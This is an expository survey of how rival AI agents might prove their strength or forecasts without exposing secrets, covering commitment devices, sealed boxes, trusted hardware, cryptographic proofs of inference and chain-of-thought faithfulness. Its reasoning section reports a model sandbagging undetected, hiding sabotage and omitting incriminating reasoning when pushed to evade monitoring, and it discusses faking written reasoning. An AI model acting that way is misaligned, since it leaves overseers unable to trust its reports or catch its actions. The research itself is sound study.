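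The result can fail when there are only two types, as in the running example. When A makes the offer, B can raise its average from 40 to 50 by committing to the rule described earlier, which groups every strong B with a third of the weak Bs. Without the commitment, every weak B would join the group and the gain would disappear.

Suppose that a third of weak Bs win 21% of the time instead of 20%. Strong Bs and the 21% Bs could then prove the odd statement "I win either 80% or 21% of the time". The other weak Bs couldn't, because it would be false. A would respond much as it did to the committed rule, and B would again average about 50. Hard evidence has the same effect here as the commitment because it keeps most weak Bs out of the group that can prove the statement.

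In practice, B would need a way to prove such an odd statement without revealing anything more, and both sides would have to expect this outcome. When A makes the offer, other outcomes are possible, including complete silence. Ali and colleagues find that people buying insurance may do better or worse if they can reveal medical information, depending on which outcome arises. In 2008, the United States banned health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that people would feel compelled to disclose them.

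### What an AI agent could safely show

An agent can most safely reveal facts that its rival can't act on. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has four equally likely states. In two of them, the defender can be sure of winning if it knows the state, and the same is true of the attacker in the other two. If an AI announces every state publicly, the defender wins half the time, as it would with no announcement. If the AI announces only the two states that favour the defender, the defender wins three quarters of the time.

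The table applies this test to facts about an AI agent. The judgements in it are inferences from the research above, since none of these studies tested them on real agents.

| What B shows | What A could do with it | As evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Money or other reserves | Very little | Partial, because resources are not skill |
| Computing power | Attack the site, but not quickly match it | Partial, for the same reason |
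| Results on agreed tasks, with methods hidden | Learn what to prepare for | Good if the tasks resemble the fight |
| A flaw in A's systems | Repair it, perhaps within hours | Good, but B can use it only once |
| Its plan | Prepare a response | Good, but the plan may stop working |
| Its full code and model weights | Rehearse against a copy and look for weaknesses | Very good, but also the most dangerous |

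The facts that are safest to reveal are also the least conclusive. A strong B gets at least 70 in a midway settlement only if A is at least five-sixths sure that B is strong. If A starts at even odds, a strong B must therefore be at least five times as likely as a weak B to be able to show the evidence. That ratio rises to ten if showing the evidence lowers a strong B's payoff by five points. If it lowers the payoff by ten points, only complete proof is enough. A large computing budget may not meet even the fivefold standard, because a weak agent could rent the computing power.

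Showing its plans is especially risky for B if its advantage is that it can calculate further ahead than A. The main theorem of Mattsson and colleagues is that in almost all games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an attacker who learns the defender's best strategy can find its own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations. Computer scientists believe this is easier than working out the strategy from scratch. If B published its plan, A would therefore benefit from B's calculations.

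For an AI agent, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe at military bases could be extreme. Inspectors can visit one building on a base and stay out of the rest. But a model's skills, weaknesses and bargaining limits may all lie in the same set of weights, so an inspector with a full copy could look for all of them. The harm comes from what A does with the copy, so B could risk showing more if some device limited how A could use the copy.

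## Can evidence be shared on condition that it is not exploited?

B might show A more if it could release its evidence only after A had committed not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents with this ability, starting with the country that prefers war to an inspection because inspectors who measured its army would also find its weak point.

To add their example to the running one, suppose B has a weak point in one of two places, and A thinks both equally likely. A can strike one of them whether or not there is a war. If A strikes the right place, it gains 20 and B loses 30, but if it strikes the wrong one, A loses 30. (These figures, and those below for the running example, are simple arithmetic.) A would lose 5 on average by guessing, so it leaves both places alone. After an inspection, A would know where to strike. A strong B that let the inspectors in would get 80 in the settlement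 and then lose 30, leaving it with 50. It can get 70 by fighting, so it keeps them out. A's promise not to strike would change nothing, because A would gain 20 by breaking it.

### Devices that respond to each other

In the model, each side hands its decisions to a commitment device, a fixed rule that takes the other side's device as its input. Each device has a disclosure function, which gives 1 (reveal the owner's type) or 0 (reveal nothing) for each device the other side might have chosen. It also has a response function, which gives the action to take in the dispute. The response can also depend on a random signal that both sides see, such as a public coin toss. Both sides choose their devices at the same time, after learning their own types, and can't change them afterwards.

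B could choose a device that shows everything if A's device is the agreed one, and otherwise shows nothing and fights. A's agreed device fights unless B's device is also the agreed one. If it is, A's device accepts 20 from a strong B or 80 from a weak one and does not exploit the weak point. A strong B then gets 80 and keeps it.

If each device waited for the other to disclose first, neither would ever disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each device check which device the other side has chosen, instead of waiting to see what that device does.

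### Which agreements are possible

Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results showing that the threat of punishment can sustain a wide range of outcomes. The one that DiGiovanni and Clifton prove has two conditions. A set of payoffs is feasible if some joint plan, which may depend on everybody's type and on the random signal, would produce it. It is individually rational if each type of each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it. For a player j of type tⱼ, this means

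xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ)].

Here xⱼ is player j's payoff under the plan, uⱼ is its payoff in the dispute, t lists every player's type, and τ₋ⱼ is the punishment the others carry out. The maximum is over j's possible replies aⱼ, and the average, E, is over the others' types, which j doesn't learn. The same punishment must work against every type of j, because the others may not know which type they are punishing.

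The theorem is that the devices can sustain exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. If everybody chooses the agreed devices, they all disclose to one another and so know enough to carry out the plan. If j switches to another device, the others still disclose among themselves, but they show j nothing and punish it. j cannot gain from this, whatever its new device does, because the plan already gave it at least as much as it could secure under punishment.

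In the running example without the weak point, the worst either side can do to the other is fight. Fighting leaves a strong B with 70, a weak B with 10 and A with 40 on average, so any peaceful division that gives each of them at least that much is possible.

| Terms | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Midway | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Among the best for B | 70 | 50 | 40 |

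The terms in the last row would be easy to recommend to both sides. Both types of B do exactly as well as they would under an even split with no believable forecast, and A gets 10 more, which is the whole saving from avoiding war.

### Why honesty needs no reward

None of the rows in the table is incentive compatible. If B merely reported its type, a weak B would claim to be strong.

With the devices, this temptation has no effect, because B's treatment depends on the type it proves, not the type it claims. A weak B can disclose that it is weak or refuse to disclose, which leads to a fight worth 10. It cannot disclose strength it lacks. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a theorem that Forges published in 2013 for similar devices without verifiable disclosure, where every equilibrium still had to be incentive compatible. Removing that requirement can make an efficient outcome possible where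 there was none. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, honest reporting may be incompatible with always reaching an efficient bargain.

Disclosure also has to be conditional on what the other side does. In 2012, Peters and Szentes proposed devices that reveal their owners' types and punish anyone who does not do the same. But these devices reveal the type whatever the other side does, so a side that has to punish its rival has already revealed its own type to that rival. The rival can exploit this, which reduces the range of agreements the devices can sustain.

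### Programs that simulate each other

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes computer programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. This arrangement is fragile, because if a different programmer writes a slightly different version for the same purpose, the two versions defect against each other. It would be better to judge a program by its behaviour. A program could cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will, but such a proof may be impossible if the other is a large neural network. Running the other program to see what it does requires much less understanding of how it works.

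However, simulation creates an endless loop, because A's program runs B's to predict what it will do, and B's program runs A's for the same reason. Oesterheld solved this for two players in 2019. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other and copies what it does. Eventually, one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every program above that one in the chain of simulations.

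The method fails with three players if each program has to simulate both of the others. As Cooper and colleagues explain, each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so their number can keep growing. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having all the programs receive the same random number between 0 and 1 at each level of simulation and cooperate unconditionally if it is below ε. The programs are not given their level, because a program that could detect it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and then defect in the real dispute.

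Private information adds a step, because a program can't follow a plan that depends on everyone's type until those types are disclosed. Each program therefore decides both whether to disclose and whether to follow the plan. It discloses to any program that discloses in return and either follows the plan or punishes someone who broke it. It follows the plan if all the others disclose and follow it too. When everyone uses this program, the simulations are certain to end once the shared number falls below ε at two consecutive levels.

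The unconditional cooperation gives a rival a small chance to cheat without punishment. If u is the highest payoff anyone could get in the dispute, the average gain from cheating is at most

u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1).

The exponent is 2 because the programs reliably punish cheating only if the random number is at least ε at both of the first two levels, which happens with probability (1 − ε)². If u is 100 and ε is 0.01, a side could gain at most about 2.0 by cheating. A smaller ε reduces this gain but makes the simulations longer.

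| ε | Largest average gain from cheating (u = 100) | Average number of levels before two low numbers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.5 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | About 1 million |

Even with two players, each simulation can start two more, one for each question. Unless the programs stored and reused their results, the work could double at every level, and no computer could sustain that for 10,100 levels. The proof shows that the simulations end, but they may take too long to prevent a war. To guarantee that they end, a program also has to cut some simulations short, so it will occasionally punish a rival that would have cooperated.

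### What the model takes for granted

DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that both sides have a common prior and agree on what each type would achieve in a war. If A inspected a strong B and still thought B would win only half the time, the two would fight even though B had hidden nothing. Such a disagreement could easily arise over a new weapon or AI system that nobody has seen in combat.

The assumption that B can prove its type is demanding because a weak B has to prove that it has no drones beyond those it shows. A strong B only has to show its thousand drones. If a strong B planning a surprise could leave most of its drones out of the inspection, it could pass for weak, and the devices would treat its disclosure as complete and not punish it.

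The random signal is a smaller problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the players could all use the same natural source of randomness if no third party supplied one. Cooper and colleagues show that, with shared randomness, programs that simulate one another can reach any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly more than it could secure under punishment, but that they can't reach all of these outcomes without it. These results are for games without private information.

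The devices also have to bind their owners. A must be unable to strike the weak point after learning where it is, and it must fight B if B refuses to disclose, even if A would by then rather make a new offer. Two software agents on the same computer system might accept such limits, but a government could probably still overrule a device that controlled its army.

The theorem permits many agreements but does not determine which one the two sides will adopt. In the table of possible terms above, A's average share runs from 40 to 60. If A's device is set to require the terms in the first row and B's device those in the last, each classifies the other as having broken the agreement, and war follows even though both sides built their devices to prevent it. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this danger and call for the sides to coordinate on the plan, or to use devices that can accept several reasonable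 plans.

Greater transparency does not rule out bad outcomes either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that can see one another fully, partly or not at all. If a pair of actions is an equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always take those actions are also in equilibrium, however much each can see. For example, if either side can start a war alone, two programs that always fight are in equilibrium, because neither can keep the peace by changing only its own behaviour.

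DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an idealised standard. They think present AI systems and human institutions are not transparent enough and cannot make the conditional commitments the model requires. An agent would have to show that the code it shared really governs its behaviour, and that code might reveal its private information as soon as the rival read it. They suggest building agents in separate modules, so that an agent could show its strategy without revealing this information. But a neural network's commitments may be spread through its parameters, and two networks trained by different developers may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the developers have planned for it.

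An AI agent could lack these abilities even if it were loyal to the people in charge of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that such loyalty is not enough to prevent conflicts those people would not endorse, and gives failures of cooperative capabilities as one reason. Rivals in a race to build advanced AI may also have little time to develop shared devices, and each might fear that opening its systems early would put it at a disadvantage.

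### Inspection inside a sealed box

Even if A's device prevents it from striking B's weak point in this dispute, A will still know where it is when the next dispute begins. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a way to keep A from learning it. Both agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what the two devices would do and report only the resulting actions and the types the devices agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The box needs no mediator because the agents and their copies make all the decisions.

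In the running example, B's copy brings B's records, plans and the location of its weak point into the box, and A's copy runs whatever tests it likes. The box then needs to release only one word, "strong" or "weak", and the two sides settle on 80 for B if it is strong or 20 if it is weak. A still doesn't know where to strike, and attacking on a guess would lose it 5 on average, so it doesn't need to promise restraint. A strong B gets 80, compared with 50 after an open inspection and 70 from war.

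That one word can still be dangerous if A hears it before the terms are final. In the earlier example where A can prepare for a strong opponent, A would prepare if it heard "strong", so a strong B would rather stay out of the box and attack without warning. The box could prevent this by releasing a binding settlement instead of the word. A could still infer B's strength from the terms, but it could no longer use that information to change them.

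The copies also don't have to judge B perfectly. Suppose they mistake each type for the other 5% of the time. After hearing "strong", A is 95% sure that B is strong, so the midway offer is 77, which a strong B accepts. War breaks out only when the copies mistake a strong B for a weak one, which happens in 2.5% of disputes. A strong B will accept the offer that follows a "strong" verdict as long as the copies are right at least five times in six.

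Several technologies could do the work of the box, or part of it.

| Technology | How it would protect B's secrets | What exists | What the rivals have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | A processor runs an agreed program that even the machine's owner can't read | Products on sale, some with known weaknesses | The chip's maker and design |
| Secure multi-party computation | Several computers work out a result together, each holding only a meaningless share of the data | Software, including tools for machine learning | The mathematics, and that not too many participants collude |
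| Zero-knowledge proof | B proves a statement about its data without showing the data | Methods for particular statements, costly for long lists of them | The mathematics, and A's choice of questions |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | B's secrets sit inside a program that A can run but not understand | Mostly theory | Complex and less established mathematical assumptions |

### Bargaining in trusted hardware

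*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of the hardware version for inventors, who face a similar problem to a strong B. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once it has seen the idea, it may take it without paying. The paper proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The inventor's and the investor's AI agents negotiate inside this environment. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

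To illustrate the model, suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40. Inside the hardware, the inventor can safely reveal everything, and the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The arrangement still works if the agents sometimes misjudge the price, because the investor can cap its agent's spending and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer. A could protect itself similarly by forbidding its copy to accept less than 10, which is what A would get by fighting a strong B.

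Stephenson and colleagues accept that real hardware can fail, so they suggest dividing the secret among several providers, none of which could reconstruct it alone. The providers would stay honest if the expected penalty for collusion exceeded what each could gain from it. The hardware can therefore protect secrets only up to a certain value, and an inventor with a more valuable secret should reveal only part of it. This limit is serious in a war, where a secret might be worth more to a government than any fine a chip company could pay. The government might also have legal power over the company.

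### Agents that forget

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) extend the idea from deleting a failed negotiation to forgetting chosen parts of any interaction. They imagine a pill that erases selected memories, and everyone else can see that a person has taken it. One of their examples is a war that neither side would fight if it knew the other's strength. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals negotiate based on what they saw, then forget the secret weapons and plans so that neither can use that knowledge in a later attack.

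When nobody would believe a promise not to exploit information, forgetting the information can take the promise's place. Schlegel and Sun show this with a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The shopkeeper doesn't know how much the customer values the product, only that every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If he remembers the first day, he charges 0.30 and doubles the price on the second day for a customer who bought. Customers expect this, so only those who value the product at 0.60 or more buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If customers know that he will forget them, he can charge 0.50 each day and earn 0.50 on average over the two days. Similarly, a strong B can let A look for its weak point if A will then forget where it is, because A would have nothing to gain from striking at random.

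A can't forget everything it learns. It has to remember the terms of the settlement, and it can infer from terms of 80 for B that B is strong. A human general can't erase a memory, and an AI agent could keep a hidden copy of what it saw. Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted hardware to prevent such copying. They report that running language models in the protected mode of one type of Nvidia processor slows them by no more than 7%. They also list attacks in which researchers extracted information from trusted hardware by observing its timing or its use of memory. A rival's intelligence service would have strong reasons to look for more such attacks.

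*Conditional Recall* and *NDAI Agreements* are both works of theory. Neither tests whether real agents would bargain as the models predict.

### Would language models use the box?

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested one part of the inventor's problem. Ten language models each acted for the seller of an invention and replied to a buyer's question about it. Across 2,000 runs, Bottazzi and Park varied what the model learned about its surroundings. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing about the invention) to 1 (revealed everything).

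| What the seller's model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in trusted hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in trusted hardware | 0.45 |
| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The same, but an attestation check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more guarded. A passed check, which should have reassured them, made seven disclose more and three disclose less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. An unsupported claim that the environment was secure raised average disclosure by more than the passed check added. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models recognise signs of danger but can't reliably recognise safety.

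The models were not in trusted hardware, and the checks were only text that the researchers supplied. A model that stayed guarded after a "passed" check was therefore right, although it had no way to detect that the check was not real. If an agent disclosed its secrets whenever it received text saying that a check had passed, a rival could easily obtain them by faking that text. It would be safer for ordinary software to verify the attestation before giving the model access to the secrets.

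Bottazzi and Park had earlier hoped that protected negotiation would help language models form alliances in the board game Diplomacy, where the secrets are the players' plans. The models instead formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary games and exchanged fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park suspect the models did not understand the protection, but they did not establish the cause. No participant in these experiments had to prove its strength to avoid a fight.

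### Proofs without a box

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip. With secure multi-party computation, A and B could each enter their data and learn only the result, such as the terms of a settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention it as a possible basis for their box and cite work that applies it to machine learning. Stephenson and colleagues see it more as a supplement to trusted hardware, because the participants holding pieces of a secret might collude or demand a share of the gains.

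The method keeps B's data secret but doesn't verify it. If B typed in its own chance of winning, a weak B would type 80%, and the computation would base the settlement on that false number. The inputs need their own evidence, such as readings signed by a sensor that both sides installed.

A zero-knowledge proof leaves a similar gap between what it proves and what happens in practice. B might prove, without revealing the program itself, that a program with a certain digital fingerprint passed 90% of A's tests, but A would still need to know that B will use the same program in a fight.

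Another difficulty, according to Stephenson and colleagues, is that A has to know what to ask. They imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the object for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the object is an elephant. Similarly, B could prove that it has a thousand missiles, and A might never think to ask how many have fuel. A copy of A inside a sealed box would see the missiles themselves and could decide what to check next.

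A proof can also give away too much, even if it reveals only that a statement is true. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Just announcing that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have helped rival programmes by showing that it was possible. If B proved that it could get past A's defences, A would know the defences had a hole and would start looking for it. A strong B would then have to weigh the proof like any other disclosure that weakens B.

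## Can an agent prove its forecast by showing how it was reached?

Instead of proving separate facts about its forces, B could show A how it arrived at its forecast. A would then want to verify three things:

- **Inputs:** is the evidence behind the forecast true and complete?
- **Computation:** did this model, run on these inputs, produce this number?
- **Sincerity:** does B itself act on this forecast?

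A correct computation is worth little if B can choose the inputs. Suppose B has fought 20 practice contests that closely resemble the real fight. A strong B has won 16 of them and a weak B has won 4. Both sides agree on a program that reads the records and reports the share of wins as B's chance of winning. A weak B submits all 4 of its wins and only 1 of its 16 losses. Every record is genuine and the program correctly reports 80%, so A settles for 20 instead of 80. (The figures for the running example are again simple arithmetic.)

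If A knows that there were 20 contests, it can count every missing record as a loss, and a weak B can then get no more than 20% from the program. The rivals could verify the total by registering each contest with a third party before it starts. Counting missing records as losses does not stop a strong B from looking weak, because B can withhold 12 of its wins. Even a complete set of true records would mislead A if a weak B had practised against feeble opponents.

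B may also know something that isn't in the records the program uses. Suppose a weak B has just found a flaw in A's defences that raises B's chances of winning to 80%. The program will still report 20%, and B will fight rather than accept 20. The forecast is correct given the records, but B acts on a different one. Acting on a forecast doesn't make it true either, because a pledge to refuse low offers doesn't change B's chances of winning.

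### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. B could send A this text along with its forecast. But a weak B can argue for 80% as easily as a strong one, so the text is cheap talk unless something makes a false version hard to produce. Any facts in it that A can check are inputs to the forecast and need their own evidence. The rest is informative only if the model can't leave out its real reasons.

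Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually drives the model's answer. Researchers can test this by planting a cue in the prompt, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue when the answer follows it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that such cues swayed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after the cuts, mistakes or filler, the original reasoning may not have produced it. Rewording keeps the meaning, so in that test a changed answer is the warning sign. The results varied between models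 and tasks.

Models trained to reason at length have done better. *Lie to Me* cites a test in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. However, the test used only one kind of cue, a hint that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense. In the same year, a paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

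A weak B would gain more from leaving things out than from stating falsehoods, and omissions are hard to spot. *Lie to Me* reports that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, and that some model families are much harder to monitor than others.

The newest evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that observers can tell less about what Astra is doing from its reasoning than they could with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage.

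OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which presumably excludes forecasting a war. But OpenAI can read what Astra writes while it works, whereas A sees only what B sends. B could reason in private and then write a more flattering text for A.

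Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, the score for this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. As a rough illustration, suppose a strong B could always write convincing reasoning for an 80% forecast, and a weak B could do so with a probability equal to these scores.

| Chance that a weak B writes convincing reasoning | A's belief that B is strong after reading it | Midway offer to B | Does a strong B accept? |
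|---|---|---|---|
| 16.1% | 86% | 72 | Yes |
| 29.6% (the better of two attempts at 16.1%) | 77% | 66 | No |
| 60.9% | 62% | 57 | No |

OpenAI's scores don't measure the ability to fake a forecast, so the table shows only how little control is enough to make the evidence unreliable. If a weak B succeeds in faking its forecast more than one time in five, a strong B would rather fight than accept the offer.

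A could also compare B's written reasoning with what happens inside B's model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a model's internal computation in words at each step and trains a classifier to find where the written reasoning departs from it. B would have to open its network to inspection, so it would probably agree only if this took place in something like a sealed box.

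### Proving that a model produced the number

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a particular model produced a particular output: trusted hardware, having others repeat the computation, statistical fingerprints of the computation, and cryptographic proof. All four are evidence about the computation, not about the inputs or B's sincerity.

With trusted hardware, the processor attests which program it ran, with little slowdown. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the verifier must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Repeating the computation avoids the need for that trust but usually requires someone else to hold the model's weights and see its inputs, which B wants to keep secret.

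To use a cryptographic proof, B first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. B then attaches to each output a proof that the committed model produced it from the stated input. A can check the proof without having the weights. In 2025, this was practical only for small models. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, worked with models the size of GPT-2, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as some current models. By November 2026, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve (described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026) could handle models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

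The table also includes measurements of two other systems, DeepProve from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The tests used different hardware and covered different amounts of text, so the comparison is only rough.

| System | Model | Parameters | Work covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | One inference | About 22 seconds |
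| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds at its average speed |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) with the model that FlashProve uses.

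Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary inference. Checking either proof takes less than 20 seconds. Producing proofs is expensive for a chatbot, but the expense is trivial in a dispute worth fighting over, since Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, which is far too few for a military dossier. Solberg used Sable to prove a run of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. But Sable's proofs reveal some of the values inside the computation, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are public. These systems also serve customers who already know the prompt, whereas B would want to hide its inputs from A as well. Song's design can keep parts of the prompt secret, but Song reports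 complete proofs only for models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while most models run on rounded decimals. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong describes a test of FlashProve in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, in which none of 192 normally generated replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every position. Rivals could avoid this mismatch by agreeing to use the whole-number version for the forecast. Song instead proves the model in its normal form and accepts small rounding differences, but with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass.

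The rivals also have to agree on what the proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's next choice after a given text. A forecast could be a single token, but if B had written the text before it, the proof would show only that the model gave that forecast when given B's argument. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, though by a looser standard.

B could also exploit the model's randomness. Suppose the agreed model, run on a weak B's true records, wrongly forecasts 80% one time in twenty. If B could run it 20 times and submit the best result, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one 80% forecast. Sable prevents this by deriving the model's random choices from a number supplied by the client, a role A could take. The rivals would also have to fix the prompt in advance, or B could reword it until it got the forecast it wanted.

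A proof can cover an agent's whole run as well as a single answer. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a whole run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds. But such a proof doesn't show that the agent's inputs were true. An agent preparing a conflict forecast might consult databases and sensors, and Song explicitly excludes whether information from such outside tools is true. If B's agent used a false report, the proof would show only that the agent processed it correctly.

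### A forecasting model that both sides run

The rivals could agree on one forecasting model, fix its instructions and run it together on evidence from both sides, using trusted hardware or secure multi-party computation. They would need both to keep their data private and to verify the run. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method for keeping data private while a model runs can also provide a way to verify the run with little computation.

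A joint model could also make B's sincerity less important if its forecast automatically set the terms. If the model forecast 80%, B would get 80, whatever B privately believed. The forecast wouldn't have to be exact, because a strong B would accept any forecast of at least 70%. But if the model put a strong B's chances at 60%, perhaps because it had no comparable war to learn from, B would withdraw and fight.

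Each side would still want to give the model evidence that favoured it. A could add what it knew about B, such as satellite images of B's bases, but it couldn't supply facts that only B had. The table summarises which of the three questions each method can answer, as inferred from the research above.

| Method | Are the inputs true and complete? | Did this model produce this number? | Does B act on it? |
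|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Only where A can check the facts | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Hardware attestation | No | Yes, if A trusts the chip | Only if the attested program also controls B's actions |
| Cryptographic proof | No | Yes, for the part it covers | No |
| Jointly run model | Partly, because A can add evidence | Yes, if the shared system is secure | Partly, if the forecast sets binding terms |

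### How does A know that it has the true copy?

A can use these methods to learn about a particular model, but it needs to know about the agent it will face in a fight. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), suggested that highly capable AI systems might let rivals inspect copies of them until the rivals understood their commitments. A reader asked how a rival could tell a true copy from a fake. Clifton agreed that the question was important and said research had neglected it. He knew of plenty of work on open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's code, but of no paper that really discussed how a player could be confident that it had received the other's actual code. He thought advanced systems might find a solution that people can't foresee, but might also find such ways to deceive each other.

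Proofs of inference now solve part of this problem. Help Net Security notes that outside evaluators normally can't confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves to the public. With a system like FlashProve, A could inspect a model, record its fingerprint, and later demand proof that the same model wrote each of B's messages. But the proofs cover only the outputs that B attaches them to, so B could negotiate through the inspected model and use a different one to command its forces.

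A weak B that wanted to look strong could hand over a powerful model that it had downloaded but couldn't afford to run on a large scale. A could expose this by asking B to run the model on many tasks at short notice. A strong B that wanted to look weak would only have to hide its best model, and no proof about one model can show that B doesn't have a better one.

The rivals could close this gap if every important action had to pass through a gate that accepted only orders with a valid proof. A bank could run such a gate for payments, which might be enough for software agents in a dispute over money. For a war, every weapon B owned would need a gate, including weapons A didn't know about.

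Clifton adds that a true copy might still be too complex to assess. To learn how willing a large AI system was to fight, a rival might have to run simulations that need a lot of computing power to see what it would do in many situations. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe a neural network's weights as incomprehensible to other agents and propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code instead. A language model may be able to read a particular program well enough to predict what it will do, although no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program.

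### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read 239 programs that people had written to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, getting 88.0% right after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It still got 84.2% right after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

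For comparison, the copies in the sealed box had to judge B correctly at least five times in six (83%). The best model just met that standard, and newer models would probably do better. But the models were asked a much simpler question than whether B is strong, and none of the programs' writers were trying to mislead a rival who would read the code.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten rounds. Before rewriting its program, a player could read the one its opponent had used in the previous round, and the programs could also read each other's code during play. Some players had instructions only to maximise their own score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player earns a point for collecting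 a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour.

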